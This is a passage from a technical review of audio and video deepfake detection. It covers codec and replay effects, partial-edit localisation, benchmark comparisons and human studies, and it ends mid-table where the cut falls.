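High-bitrate conventional compression did almost no harm to detection. Neural codecs erased the larger AntiDeepfake model's advantage over XLS-R + SLS. On another dataset, Fake-or-Real, they raised the AntiDeepfake model's EER from 1.0% to an average of 51.2%. Abdullah and colleagues attribute this to its training data, which included real speech rebuilt by a neural codec that the developers had labelled fake.

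An ordinary EER doesn't show whether a codec makes real speech look fake or fake speech look real. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, separated the two by coding one class at a time. If *B* is the genuine speech, *S* the fakes and *C* the codec, they calculate

$$H_1 = \text{EER}(C(B),\, S), \qquad H_2 = \text{EER}(B,\, C(S)).$$

A high $H_1$ means that coding makes genuine speech look fake, and a high $H_2$ means that it hides traces in the fakes. With the detector AASIST, the codecs DAC and EnCodec had a high $H_1$ and a low $H_2$ at low bitrates. A third codec, designed to preserve more of the speech's meaning, showed the opposite pattern.

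Kim and colleagues then changed the codec instead of the detector. They added small trainable modules to DAC and penalised the codec during training whenever AASIST misclassified the rebuilt speech. At 0.5 kbps, an extremely low bitrate, AASIST's EER fell from 63.5% to 13.7%. The EER of RawNet2, which wasn't used to train the codec, fell from 25.7% to 13.2%. This could help if makers of calling apps adopted such a codec, but people running a detector usually can't choose how callers' speech is compressed.

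Abdullah and colleagues took the more practical approach of retraining an XLS-R detector, giving it each clip in original and coded forms and penalising differences between the two sets of features. They report an average EER of 12.8% on coded speech, against 28.7% for the seven existing detectors. A fairer comparison is with their own detector without the new training, which averaged 24.1%. Nearly all of the gain came from Fake-or-Real, where the EER fell from 41.9% to 9.8%. On In-the-Wild, the EER stayed at about 23% on coded speech and rose from 8.3% to 18.0% on the original clips. The training used the same seven codecs as the test, so the results are little evidence of how the detector would handle new ones.

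### When does processed speech stop being real?

Most people would consider a person's speech genuine even after a neural codec compresses the call. But a detector trained with such speech labeled genuine may learn to ignore traces that also occur in fakes. Xiao, Lux and colleagues (2026), in *How to Label Resynthesized Audio*, measured this trade-off with a detector that combines XLS-R and AASIST. They trained it with and without real speech that the codec Mimi had rebuilt. CSM, one of the generators in the test, also uses Mimi.

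| Label for the rebuilt speech in training | EER, original real speech against all fakes | EER, coded real speech against all fakes | EER, original real speech against CSM fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not used | 10.7% | 22.1% | 7.5% |
| Genuine | 8.7% | 11.3% | 14.3% |
| Fake | 11.5% | 27.0% | 6.2% |

Labelling the rebuilt speech as genuine worked better overall, but it nearly doubled the error on CSM. With EnCodec and DAC, which were designed for compression, it slightly reduced the error on the generators that use them. This labelling therefore seems to harm detection most when the codec was built mainly for speech generation.

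Speech restoration raises the same problem, because the software may generate the cleaned speech with a neural network rather than just filter out noise. In *What Counts as Real?*, Bokkahalli Satish, Lameris and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the open detector DF Arena 1B on real and fake speech, some of which they had altered to sound breathy or creaky. Training on the output of one harmless tool evidently didn't help enough with another. When they tested the detector on speech cleaned by a restoration tool called Sidon, it correctly accepted only 11.8% of the genuine speech, and its EER was 38.2%. Adding Sidon's output to the training data raised the share of genuine speech accepted to 88.1% and cut the EER to 2.3%.

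Li and colleagues, by contrast, found that running a commercial speech enhancer before detection improved accuracy on noisy and MP3-compressed clips. The two results are compatible because Li and colleagues set the threshold at the EER point, so they would not have noticed if enhancement had made all the clips look more fake. An operator who adds an enhancer has to check the false alarm rate at the existing threshold.

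Ordinary audio production can cause false alarms. Staněk and colleagues found that reducing the difference between loud and quiet passages, as broadcasters often do, made their detectors more likely to flag genuine speech as fake. *AUDDT* (Zhu, Guimarães and colleagues, 2025) reports that a standard wav2vec 2.0 detector was sensitive to harmless traces of codecs, vocoders and enhancement.

One remedy is to train the detector to judge separately whether a human produced the speech and whether software has processed it. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues did this with a four-class version of their detector. On speech from ASVspoof 5, it recognised processing almost perfectly, but in one run it labelled 683 of 2,000 processed genuine clips as processed fakes. Separate labels make the output more informative, but they don't solve the harder problem of telling human speech from fake speech.

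### Replayed fakes

Replay is an old attack on voice login, but it also matters for deepfake detectors, because playing a fake through a loudspeaker can make it look genuine. If *x* is the original sound, the microphone records roughly

$$y(t) = (h * x)(t) + n(t),$$

where *n* is noise and *h* describes how the loudspeaker, room and microphone together respond to a brief click. The asterisk stands for convolution, which adds up delayed and scaled copies of the sound.

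Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025), in *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection*, played and re-recorded real and fake speech through 109 combinations of loudspeaker and microphone. The EER of their best detector, which combined wav2vec 2.0 with AASIST, rose from 4.7% on the original files to 18.2% on the replays. Almost all the new errors were missed fakes. The detector's accuracy on genuine clips barely changed, from 98.3% to 97.7%, but its accuracy on fakes from XTTS v2 fell from 100% to 59.4%.

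Adding moderate noise to the original files changed accuracy by at most about three percentage points, so noise alone can't explain the drop. The more likely cause is *h*. Li and colleagues' results support this, since adding one echo delayed by a tenth of a second reduced their wav2vec 2.0 detector's accuracy from 98.7% to 55.8%.

When Müller and colleagues retrained their detector on speech with simulated room effects, its EER on the replays fell to 11.0%. They took the effects from the same rooms and equipment as the test, so the EER might be higher in an unfamiliar room.

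Training on real replays doesn't remove the problem either. In *ReplayFactor*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report that a detector trained on the replay dataset EchoFake had an EER of 0.27% under familiar conditions and 11.86% under new ones. Their own detector lowered the EER under new conditions to 3.05%. One part checks whether the voice is human, and another checks whether the clip is a replay, aided by hand-designed spectral features. A simpler detector with the same encoder and back end reached 7.26%, so the new design accounts for only part of the gain.

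The 3.05% also comes from a test in which He and colleagues count replayed human speech as an attack. That makes sense for a bank's login system, but most users, such as a journalist with a phone recording of a radio broadcast, would want to know whether the original voice was human or fake. Telling replayed human speech from replayed fakes remained much harder.

Unfamiliar equipment seems to hurt detection more than unfamiliar generators do. On a Chinese dataset from He and colleagues, their detector correctly identified 97.0% of replayed fakes from new generators, 83.0% of those recorded with new devices, and 73.8% when both were new. They observed that two loudspeakers weakened sound above 4 kHz in different ways, which may be part of the reason.

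### Partial fakes

A forger can also change only a small part of a real recording. *Partially Edited Audio* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of changing "I won the election" to "I stole the election". Older methods generate the new word separately and splice it in, while newer ones generate it from the speech on both sides, which makes the joins smoother.

A single score for the whole clip can hide such an edit. Suppose a detector averages its scores over time and a share *q* of the clip is fake. The clip's score is then

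$$\bar{s} = (1-q)\,s_{\text{genuine}} + q\,s_{\text{fake}}.$$

If one fake word lasts 0.4 seconds in a five-second clip, *q* is 0.08. With a score of 4 for the genuine speech and −4 for the fake word, the average is 3.36, and the clip still looks genuine. Real detectors often use attention instead of a plain average, but they can have the same problem. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), the company's paper on its detector, gives these results on LlamaPartialSpoof, a set of short, natural-sounding edits:

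| Share of the clip that is fake | Fakes caught |
|---|---|
| All of it | 99.97% |
| 50% or more | 95.08% |
| 25–50% | 65.17% |
| 10–25% | 26.73% |
| Under 10% | 4.00% |

The detector raised no false alarms on 10,573 genuine clips, so its threshold was stricter than it needed to be. At the EER threshold, it would miss 5.6% of all the fakes instead of 18.5%, while flagging 5.6% of the genuine clips. *Same Speaker, Not Human* (2026) warns of a similar dilution in forensic work, where examiners compare a whole recording with a known speaker's voice.

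#### Finding the edit

A frame-level detector avoids the average by scoring each moment separately:

1. An encoder such as WavLM turns the recording into a list of features for every 20 milliseconds.
2. The back end compares each frame with its neighbours and scores it. Some designs also predict where real and fake speech meet.
3. A threshold marks the suspicious frames, and neighbouring ones form a segment with a start and end time.

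Training requires a label for every frame. *Split and Conquer Partial Deepfake Speech* (2026) reports a frame-level EER of 6.55% on PartialSpoof, an older dataset of real speech with fake segments spliced in.

Detectors trained only on older kinds of edits make more errors on newer ones. For *PartialEdit*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2025) had a language model change a word in each transcript, generated the new word with one of four neural editors, and pasted it into the original recording. A clip-level detector trained on the older PartialSpoof dataset had an EER of 2.6% on PartialSpoof and 23.7% on PartialEdit. When it was trained on both datasets, its EER was 3.0% on PartialSpoof and 2.6% on PartialEdit.

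The frame-level detector had an EER of 2.8% when trained on all four editors. When trained on only one version of the Audiobox editor, it had an EER of 15% to 22% on the two editors from other developers.

Fursule, Nallaguntla and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Partial-Edit Deepfake Localization*, report 2.2% on two of the editors, but they scored 160-millisecond frames instead of 20-millisecond ones. *Spoof Localization as Boundary Regression* (2026) notes that changing the frame length also changes the correct labels, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Deletions were the hardest edits to locate, with an EER of 4.8%, against 2.1% for substitutions. This may be because a deletion leaves no new word to find, though Fursule and colleagues did not establish the cause.

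Neural editors often pass the whole recording through a codec, including the words they leave unchanged. On such recordings, Zhang and colleagues' frame-level detector had an EER of 47.1%, close to guessing. The EER fell to 5.3% when they trained the detector on similar recordings and labelled codec-processed real speech as genuine. That label is suitable for finding changed words, but an investigator who wants to know which parts of the original signal survive would need a different one.

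Joins can also mislead a detector. The survey of partially edited audio reports that detectors rely heavily on the joins in spliced fakes, but an editor who cuts a cough from a genuine interview also leaves a join. In *Temporal Anchors and Editing Sensitivity in Partial Speech Spoofing*, Su, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested splices between two pieces of real speech and reduced the false alarms by augmenting the training data. However, the retrained detector missed more of the synthetic speech when the threshold was set for a 5% false alarm rate on development data.

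## Do audio detectors perform worse than video detectors?

The claim that audio detection lags behind video can mean that audio detectors are less accurate, that they cope worse with unfamiliar fakes, or that they have had fewer datasets and less research. Dataset builders come closest to making this claim. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) lists 14 earlier video datasets and only seven for audio. *Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics* (Roca, Postiglione and colleagues, 2025) criticizes most benchmarks for still mainly covering images and deepfake videos. Neither paper says that audio detectors are less accurate, and audio detectors mostly score better than video detectors in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*.

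### Does audio have fewer datasets?

The size of the gap between the number of video and audio datasets depends on which ones are counted. Roca and colleagues list 14 video datasets and 12 audio datasets. Chandra and colleagues include only popular datasets, and they leave out ASVspoof 5, which wasn't public at the time. They also omit MLAAD, a multilingual collection with 76,000 synthetic clips, which Roca and colleagues include.

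Audio detection is at least as old a field as video detection. The oldest audio dataset in Roca and colleagues' lists, from the 2015 ASVspoof contest, came out three years before the oldest video dataset. Audio datasets can also be larger. The longest one in Chandra and colleagues' tables has 3,359 hours of speech, while the longest video dataset has 1,886 hours.

Audio had a shortage of recordings from ordinary use. Chandra and colleagues list three earlier video datasets collected from the internet but only one for audio, In-the-Wild. None of the seven audio datasets they list covered more than two languages.

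It is harder to say whether audio gets less research than video. Companies at least don't seem to neglect it, since those that worked with Chandra and colleagues supplied eight audio models and six video models for testing.

The Microsoft-Northwestern-WITNESS benchmark (MNW), which Roca and colleagues released in July 2025, has far more audio than video. They generated 250 clips with each of 40 voice generators, then made three altered copies of every clip by adding random noise, adding background sound or changing the speed, for a total of 40,000 fakes. The first release had 270 videos, ten from each of 27 generators, all with the sound removed. Roca and colleagues argue that a few samples from many generators make a better test than millions of samples from a few.

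The audio part is larger but not necessarily more realistic. Its 40 voice generators don't include ElevenLabs, while the video generators include commercial services such as OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 3. The 40,000 clips also contain no genuine speech, so they can't be used to measure how often a detector flags a real voice. A separate part of MNW contains real cases that journalists and human rights workers sent to WITNESS, a human rights group, for expert analysis.

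The July 2025 paper describes the dataset but does not score any detectors. *The Microsoft-Northwestern-WITNESS Benchmark for Deepfake Detection* (Roca, Postiglione and colleagues, March 2026), the journal version, advises buyers not to use MNW to judge commercial tools. The reason, given in the earlier paper, is that nobody can stop a company from training on the test data. Microsoft's project page dates the latest update to spring 2026.

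### Which detectors did better on suspected fakes from 2024?

Chandra and colleagues tested audio, video and image detectors on material that people had suspected of being fake. Most of it came from TrueMedia.org, a free site where journalists, fact-checkers and later the general public could submit files, and the rest came from X posts that users had flagged. The dataset has 45.1 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites. Much of the audio is the soundtrack of the videos, so the audio and video sets are better matched than in most comparisons.

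The researchers tested three open detectors for each medium. They then fine-tuned each detector on 60% of the data and tested it on the other 40%. These are the AUCs for video and audio:

| Detector | Medium | On its original test data | On Deepfake-Eval-2024 | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenConViT | Video | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| FTCN | Video | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| StyleFlow | Video | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
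| AASIST | Audio | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| RawNet2 | Audio | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| P3 (self-supervised front end) | Audio | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.92 |

According to Chandra and colleagues, the AUC of the open detectors fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. The video figure doesn't match their table, in which the three video detectors lost 34%, 43% and 46%, an average of 41%. Swapping the real and fake labels for GenConViT would change its AUC from 0.63 to 0.37 and bring the average to 50%. The text also gives 0.58 as the highest AUC of any open detector, which is lower than GenConViT's 0.63, so the researchers probably corrected the table but not the text.

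With the corrected figure, AUC fell by a slightly larger percentage for audio detectors than for video detectors. But the percentage fall is a poor measure, because an AUC of 0.5 is already chance. Before fine-tuning, none of the six detectors was much use, although GenConViT was a little better than the rest.

Fine-tuning helped the audio detectors much more than the video detectors, and all three audio detectors ended up ahead of the best video detector. Some of the improvement in either medium may come from near-copies. The dataset keeps different versions of the same item, such as two crops of one video, and these could appear in both the training and test sets.

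The commercial systems showed a similar gap. The best audio model had an AUC of 0.93 and an accuracy of 89%, compared with 0.79 and 78% for the best video model. The third-best audio model, with an AUC of 0.90, also outperformed every video model. No commercial system reached 90% accuracy, the level that Chandra and colleagues take as a lower bound for trained analysts.

#### How the labels favour audio

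The commercial audio scores are probably too high because commercial detectors helped to decide some of the labels. When the team couldn't tell from a recording's source whether it was fake, they labelled it fake only if it contained something audibly suspicious and at least two commercial audio detectors rated it more than 80% likely to be fake. A fake that those detectors missed could therefore be labelled "unknown" and drop out of the test.

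Chandra and colleagues adopted this rule because a skilled human impressionist can sound just like a clone. They think the rule probably explains why the commercial audio models did so well. They don't say how many labels depended on it, so the size of the bias is unknown.

This problem should affect the fine-tuned results less, because AASIST, RawNet2 and P3 were not used in the labelling, though their scores would also be inflated if the hardest fakes were missing. The gap between 0.92 and 0.82 is therefore better evidence than the gap between 0.93 and 0.79.

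#### Music and other weak points

A detector with good average accuracy can also do much worse on some kinds of clips. The fine-tuned audio detectors were 17.94 percentage points less accurate on clips with background music, and the share of fakes they missed was 26.12 points higher. This matters in practice because forgers often add music. Accuracy was 7.66 points lower on clips with other background noise and 7.21 points lower on clips in languages other than English. It was 35.39 points lower on silent clips, which is less surprising because they contain no voice to judge.

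Video detectors had comparable gaps. Even after fine-tuning, they were 16.85 points less accurate on videos that mixed real and fake faces. They were 35.47 points less accurate on videos with changes outside the face, such as an altered object or location.

### What happens when the speakers are the same?

Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026) come closer to a like-for-like comparison in *The DeepSpeak Dataset*, because their fake voices and fake videos imitate the same group of people. They paid 500 volunteers to record themselves at home. They then cloned the voices with three commercial services, including ElevenLabs, and made fake videos with 14 engines that swap faces, alter lips or animate a still photograph.

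They tested existing detectors as released, then retrained them on DeepSpeak, with different people in the training and test parts. The table gives the average of each detector's accuracy on real and on fake clips, for a selection of the detectors:

| Detector | Medium | As released | Retrained on DeepSpeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | Audio | 60% | 99% |
| RawNet2 | Audio | 54% | 94% |
| LAION-CLAP features with a random forest | Audio | 67% | 93% |
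| GenConViT (VAE version) | Video | 64% | 94% |
| LipFD, which compares lips with sound | Video and audio | 51% | 74% |
| FreqNet | Video | 40% | 74% |

As released, the best audio and video detectors were about equally poor. After retraining, both were good, with audio slightly ahead.

The audio detectors had the easier task, since they had to learn the traces of only three voice services. Their thresholds may also have been more favourable. AASIST's accuracy was almost identical on real and fake speech, which suggests that its threshold was set at the EER point using the test labels. GenConViT, as released, correctly classified 88.5% of the real videos but only 39.2% of the fakes, so a different threshold might have improved its average accuracy.

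### How do video detectors cope with newer fakes?

Every fake video in DeepSpeak starts from footage or a photograph of a real person, but newer generators can create the whole scene. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested nine video detectors on fully generated videos.

The 271 real clips each show one person speaking to a camera, at a podium or in a studio. A language model described each clip from four of its frames. Seven video generators, including Veo 3.1 and Kling 3.0, made 2,420 fakes from these descriptions, in some cases also using the real clip's first frame as a starting point. All the clips are silent, last five seconds and have the same resolution.

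The best detector, GenD-PE, had an AUC of 0.697 and an EER of 35.9%. Six of the other eight had AUCs between 0.44 and 0.57. Two detectors that look for flaws in movement over time had AUCs of 0.943 and 0.923 on Celeb-DF++, a dataset of face swaps and animated faces, but only 0.498 and 0.631 on DF26.

The scores behind these averages vary widely between generators. One of the movement-based detectors, PwTF-DVD, had an AUC of 0.93 on text-to-video fakes from Wan 2.2 but 0.27 on fakes from Veo 3.1. It therefore tended to rank Veo's videos as more genuine than real ones, as some speech detectors do with unfamiliar voices.

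All nine detectors had been trained on FaceForensics++, a face-manipulation dataset from 2019. To test how much of the failure was due to this old data, Shykula and colleagues retrained GenD-PE on the podium clips and on fakes of them made with one generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5. This training set was very small, since there are only 71 real podium clips. On the other two kinds of scene, the detector's AUC rose to at least 0.93 for three of the four commercial generators but stayed at about 0.70 for the fourth, Kling.

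The choice of training generator mattered a lot. Training on HunyuanVideo raised the average AUC across all generators from 0.76 to 0.82, while Wan 2.2 left it almost unchanged and LTX 2.3 lowered it to 0.72. Shykula and colleagues attribute much of the original failure to old training data, which seems right.

DF26 is strong evidence that older video detectors fail on new video, but weak evidence that fake video is harder to detect than fake speech, because none of the video detectors it tests was trained on a wide range of recent fakes, as the audio detector Teffic-Audio was. It also doesn't test commercial detectors.

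#### Phone videos and crisis footage

Video detectors can fail on ordinary phone footage even when the fakes are simple face swaps. Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026), in *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, trained 32 detector designs on three datasets each, producing 95 working detectors. Their average accuracy was 61.0% on a sample from DF40, an established benchmark, and 53.7% on videos volunteers filmed at home. Combining all 95 raised accuracy to 86.9% on DF40 but only to 60.7% on the home videos. Most of the errors were false alarms on real footage.

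*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) used a harder test, made up of the 633 generated videos, out of 16,038, that all five reviewers had judged to be real. Detectors did little better than chance at ranking these videos against matched real ones. The result is worrying, but it covers only the most convincing 4% of the fakes and is weak evidence of how detectors perform on the rest.

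#### Political videos

*Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from Teffic-Audio, tested detectors on 232 political images and 173 political videos from social media. On the videos, the best open detector had an AUC of 0.74. Hive, the best of three commercial tools, had 0.78, and the general-purpose model GPT-5 had 0.85.

GPT-5 may have recognised famous fakes by finding reports about them online, without detecting any trace of synthesis. Some paid models can search the web, and journalists or fact-checkers had already investigated the items in the dataset.

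Labeling every video fake would have been more accurate than any of the three commercial tools. It would have been right 81.5% of the time, which means 141 of the 173 videos were fake and only 32 were real. With so few real videos, an AUC of 0.78 has a margin of error of about 0.08.

Hive missed 93 of the 141 fake videos and recognised 29 of the 32 real ones, although Lin and colleagues describe it as prone to calling real videos fake. These counts follow from the rates they report. A false acceptance rate of 65.96% is 93 of the 141 fakes. An accuracy of 44.51% is 77 correct answers out of 173, and 48 of those were the remaining fakes, so 29 were real videos. Hive's threshold was too lenient, and a stricter one would probably have made it more accurate.

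The study didn't test audio detectors, so it can't show whether they perform worse than video detectors. Commercial tools did worse on its videos than on still images, for which the best AUC was 0.96.

### Do audio and video detectors fail in the same way?

In *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?*, Pagon, Shen and colleagues (2026) applied one simple method to audio, images and video. For each medium, they took a large pretrained model, left it unchanged and averaged its features over each item. They then trained a linear classifier, which only adds up weighted features, to separate real items from fakes. If this classifier nearly matches purpose-built detectors, a high score on the benchmark may require little specialised knowledge of fakes.

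| Medium | Pretrained model | Test | Linear classifier | Best specialised detector listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | V-JEPA 2 | AIGVDBench | AUC 0.885 | AUC 0.898 |
| Images | DINOv3 | Celeb-DF++ frames | AUC 0.797 | AUC 0.830 |
| Audio | XLS-R | ASVspoof 2019 LA | EER 4.78% | EER 4.04% |

The audio comparison makes the linear classifier look better than it is, because Pagon and colleagues compare it with systems from the 2019 contest. AASIST, a later specialised audio detector, reached an average EER of 1.13% on the same data, which shows that such a detector can learn something this classifier misses.

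In a test on unfamiliar voices, classifiers trained on ASVspoof 2019 had to detect fake speech from 84 English generators in MLAAD. The best classifier caught an average of 88.8% of each generator's fakes, ranging from 39.2% to 100% across generators. The test included no genuine speech, so a classifier that called everything fake would have scored 100%. We therefore can't compare the 88.8% with the AUC for video.

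Their analysis of why some generators are harder is more useful for comparing the media. They treated the features of each generator's output as a cloud of points with mean μ and covariance Σ, and measured the distance between two clouds as

$$d(1,2) = \|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2 + \operatorname{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right).$$

For each new generator *g*, they then calculated

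$$\Delta_g = d(g,\text{real}) - \min_{h} d(g,h),$$

where "real" is the genuine training data and *h* runs over the groups of fakes in the training data. When $\Delta_g$ is large, the new fakes are much closer to some familiar fakes than to real recordings.

In all three media, the classifier did better on generators with a larger $\Delta_g$. At the best layer for each medium, the rank correlation was 0.94 for video, 0.78 for audio and 0.73 for images. These figures are somewhat too high because each is the best of many layers. They still suggest that, in all three media, a new generator is hard to detect when its output is closer to the real training data than to the fakes.

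### Are people better at hearing fakes or seeing them?

Studies of people face the same problem as studies of detectors, because the difficulty depends on the fakes. Shykula and colleagues at least showed the same viewers three kinds of fake video. An estimated 118 student volunteers judged muted five-second clips, half of them fake. The table sets their results beside those from the online listening game that Müller and Choong ran with 1,768 people, and from its 2021 predecessor:

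| Test | Fakes called fake | Genuine clips called fake | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, 2021 | 72.9% | 27.3% | 45.6 points |
| Speech, 2026 | 71.2% | 35.9% | 35.3 points |
| Video, Celeb-DF++ | 74.5% | 24.5% | 50.0 points |
| Video, DeepSpeak v2 | 69.8% | 27.2% | 42.6 points |
| Video, DF26 | 52.6% | 24.0% | 28.6 points |

The last column adjusts for suspicion, since a suspicious person catches more fakes simply by calling more things fake. Someone who guesses would have a difference of zero. On this measure, listeners in 2026 did worse than viewers of the two older kinds of video but better than viewers of DF26.

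The two speech rows also show that listeners caught slightly fewer fakes than in 2021. This complicates Müller and Choong's view that listeners have grown more distrustful of real speech but no worse at hearing fakes, because suspicion alone would have led them to catch more. Listeners seem to have become both more suspicious and worse at telling real speech from fake, although the clips had also changed.

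The newest generators are the hardest to detect in both media. Listeners caught 61.3% of fakes from commercial voice services, compared with 75.4% from an older family of text-to-speech systems. When LTX 2.3 generated videos from a real first frame, viewers called only 25.2% of them fake, almost the same as the 24.0% of real clips they called fake, so they apparently couldn't tell the two apart. Several detectors still distinguished these videos from real clips fairly well, with AUCs of about 0.8, so the videos contained traces that people couldn't see.

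Practice helps listeners a little. Accuracy was 67.0% in a player's first five rounds and 71.0% for people who had played more than 15 rounds. The game used the more deceptive generators more often, so players' accuracy on fakes was lower than it would be on an even mix of generators.

Müller and Choong cite a review of 56 studies in which people were right 55.5% of the time across all media and 62% on audio, the medium on which they did best. The review predates DF26 and many of the voices in the 2026 game, so its ranking of media may no longer hold.

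Whether detectors beat people also depends on which detectors researchers test. Müller and Choong's own detector was right 94.5% of the time, compared with 68.7% for people. In Postiglione and colleagues' study, viewers were 74.3% accurate on DF40 and 78.4% accurate on the home videos, much more accurate than the average detector on both. These results don't show that detectors are good at audio and bad at video, because the audio figure is for one detector with varied training data, including some that isn't public, while the video figures are averages over 95 detectors, many of them trained on old face swaps.

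### Why can't scores from different tests be ranked?

Audio researchers tend to report the EER and video researchers the AUC, but this is the smaller difficulty. If the scores of real and fake items follow bell curves of equal width, one measure determines the other:

$$\text{EER} = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC})}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For GenD-PE's AUC of 0.697 on DF26, the formula gives an EER of 35.8%, almost exactly the published 35.9%. For the fine-tuned P3 audio detector, it gives 16.0%, and the measured value was 15.4%.

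A detector's score can depend more on which benchmark is used than on whether it detects audio or video. One video detector, DFD-FCG, scored an AUC of 0.943 on Celeb-DF++ but 0.498 on DF26. The best fine-tuned audio and video detectors on Deepfake-Eval-2024 differed by only 0.10.

Anyone could therefore choose a pair of scores to support either answer. Audio looks far better if we compare Teffic-Audio's EER of 1.3% on In-the-Wild with GenD-PE's 35.9% on DF26, but Teffic-Audio is a 2026 detector tested on fakes from 2022 or earlier, while GenD-PE was trained on data from 2019 and tested on fakes from 2025 and 2026. Video looks far better if we instead compare DFD-FCG's EER of 12.3% on Celeb-DF++ with the 57.5% that AASIST, trained on ASVspoof 2019, gets on the newer speech in SONAR.

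A fair comparison of audio and video detectors would use recordings in which both the voice and the picture might be fake. Both detectors would need training data from a similar range of generators, and the test would need fakes from generators that neither had seen. Labels would have to come from the known source of each recording, not from detectors.

In Deepfake-Eval-2024 and DeepSpeak, which meet some of these conditions, the best audio detector beat the best video detector after each had trained on similar material. This is decent evidence that audio detectors aren't generally less accurate, but weaker evidence that they are more accurate, because one dataset has doubtful labels and the other uses few voice generators. On unfamiliar fakes, detectors for both media can drop to chance accuracy, and no test here shows that audio detectors drop further. The claim that audio lags behind video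 holds up best for datasets, since those for audio had fewer real-world recordings and fewer languages. None of these comparisons covers fake singing, so audio detectors may still lag there.

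## What can a video detector use that an audio detector cannot?

A video of someone talking contains everything a voice clip does, plus a moving face that should match the sound. This is the main reason to expect audio detection to be harder. Researchers have measured some versions of the argument and only asserted others:

| Proposed reason for an audio disadvantage | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|
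| A face gives a detector more places to find a flaw | Measured, mostly on older fakes |
| A detector can check the lips against the sound | Measured, with some large failures |
| An analyst can point to a visible error | Argued only |
| Researchers neglected audio | Counted, and mostly wrong for speech |

### Flaws in the picture

A face swap puts a generated face into real footage, which can leave a seam, a change in skin texture or mismatched lighting. Shahzad, Hashmi and colleagues (2026), in *SAVe*, trained a detector to find such flaws without showing it any deepfakes. They made two slightly altered copies of each real frame, $x^s$ and $x^t$, and blended them using a soft mask $M$ over the face:

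$$\tilde{x} = M \odot x^s + (1-M) \odot x^t.$$

The blended frame shows the same person but has a faint seam, which the detector learns to recognise. Another version blends only the lips, and a separate part of the system compares the lips with the sound. These are the AUCs on FakeAVCeleb, a 2021 dataset of celebrity interviews:

| Type of fake | Whole face | Lips | Lips against sound |
|---|---|---|---|
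| Face swap (FaceSwap) | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Face swap (FSGAN) | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Altered lips (Wav2Lip) | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Cloned voice over real video | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.99 |

The seam detectors are at chance on the last row, as they should be, because the picture is real.

Compression also weakens the purely visual cues. On a second dataset, the whole-face detector's AUC fell from 0.85 on uncompressed video to 0.49 on heavily compressed video, while the AUC for comparing lips with sound fell only from 0.99 to 0.98. Averaging all the system's parts gave an AUC of 0.77 on the compressed video, so including the purely visual cues made the system worse than the lip comparison alone.

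The case for lighting and motion is weaker. Shahzad and colleagues list uneven lighting among the flaws that blending imitates, but they didn't test it separately. Lisena, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Future-Proofing Deepfake Detection by Integrating Audio, Video, and Text* that most video detectors examine frames one at a time. Detectors that do look for unnatural movement worked well on face swaps but poorly on the fully generated videos in DF26.

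Some video detectors work by detecting the seam where a generated face meets real pixels. Fully generated video has no such seam, so these detectors lose their cue as video generation moves away from face swaps. Audio detectors have rarely had an equivalent cue, because most fake speech is synthetic from start to finish.

### How a detector compares lips with sound

A speaker has to close their lips to say "p", "b" or "m", so the picture partly predicts the sound. A synchronisation detector learns this relationship from real videos. The one in *SAVe*, which follows an earlier detector called AVH-Align, works like this:

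1. Crop the mouth from each frame and divide the soundtrack into steps of the same length.
2. Use AV-HuBERT, a pretrained lip-reading model, to turn each mouth image and each step of sound into a list of features.
3. Use a small network to calculate $f_{ij}$, a score for how well sound $i$ fits mouth $j$.
4. Compare the score for the true pair with the scores for the mouths just before and after it.
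5. Combine the mismatches over the whole video. A high total suggests a fake.

For step 4, the detector turns these scores into a probability that sound $i$ belongs with the mouth at the same moment,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{f_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{f_{ij}}},$$

where $j$ runs over the nearby frames, including frame $i$ itself. Training minimises the average of $-\log p_i$. Suppose the true pair scores 3 and its two neighbours score 1 and 0. The probability is then 0.84 and the loss is 0.17. If the true pair scores 1 and a neighbour scores 3, the probability falls to 0.11 and the loss rises to 2.17. The nearby frames show the same face in the same light, so the network can do well only by learning how mouth shapes go with sounds.

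*From Talking to Singing* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) combines the mismatch $s_t$ at each frame $t$ into a single score, $\log \sum_t \exp(s_t)$. The largest mismatches dominate this sum, so a long stretch of real video is less likely to hide a brief fake.

Training only on real videos also keeps the detector from learning quirks of a particular set of fakes. For example, *DeepFake Doctor* (2025) reports that in FakeAVCeleb, every type of fake with a cloned voice starts with a short silence. Detectors trained on labelled fakes can use this silence as a shortcut, like the one in ASVspoof 2019.

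### When a fake's lips match its sound

*Detecting Deepfakes Without Seeing Any* (2023) described matching sound and video as very hard for the models of the time to generate. Lisena and colleagues now describe fakes as seamlessly synchronised, which would make checking whether sound and video match less useful for detection.

Segna, Tschesche and Rohrbach (2026), in *BabelFake*, provide measurements. They recorded 496 volunteers in five languages and made fakes with 11 video generators and four voice cloners. Some of the fakes alter the lips to fit a cloned voice, and others regenerate the lips to fit real speech. The table compares SpeechForensics, a synchronisation detector, with a detector that uses only the picture:

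| Lip generator | SpeechForensics, cloned voice | SpeechForensics, real voice | Picture only, cloned voice | Picture only, real voice |
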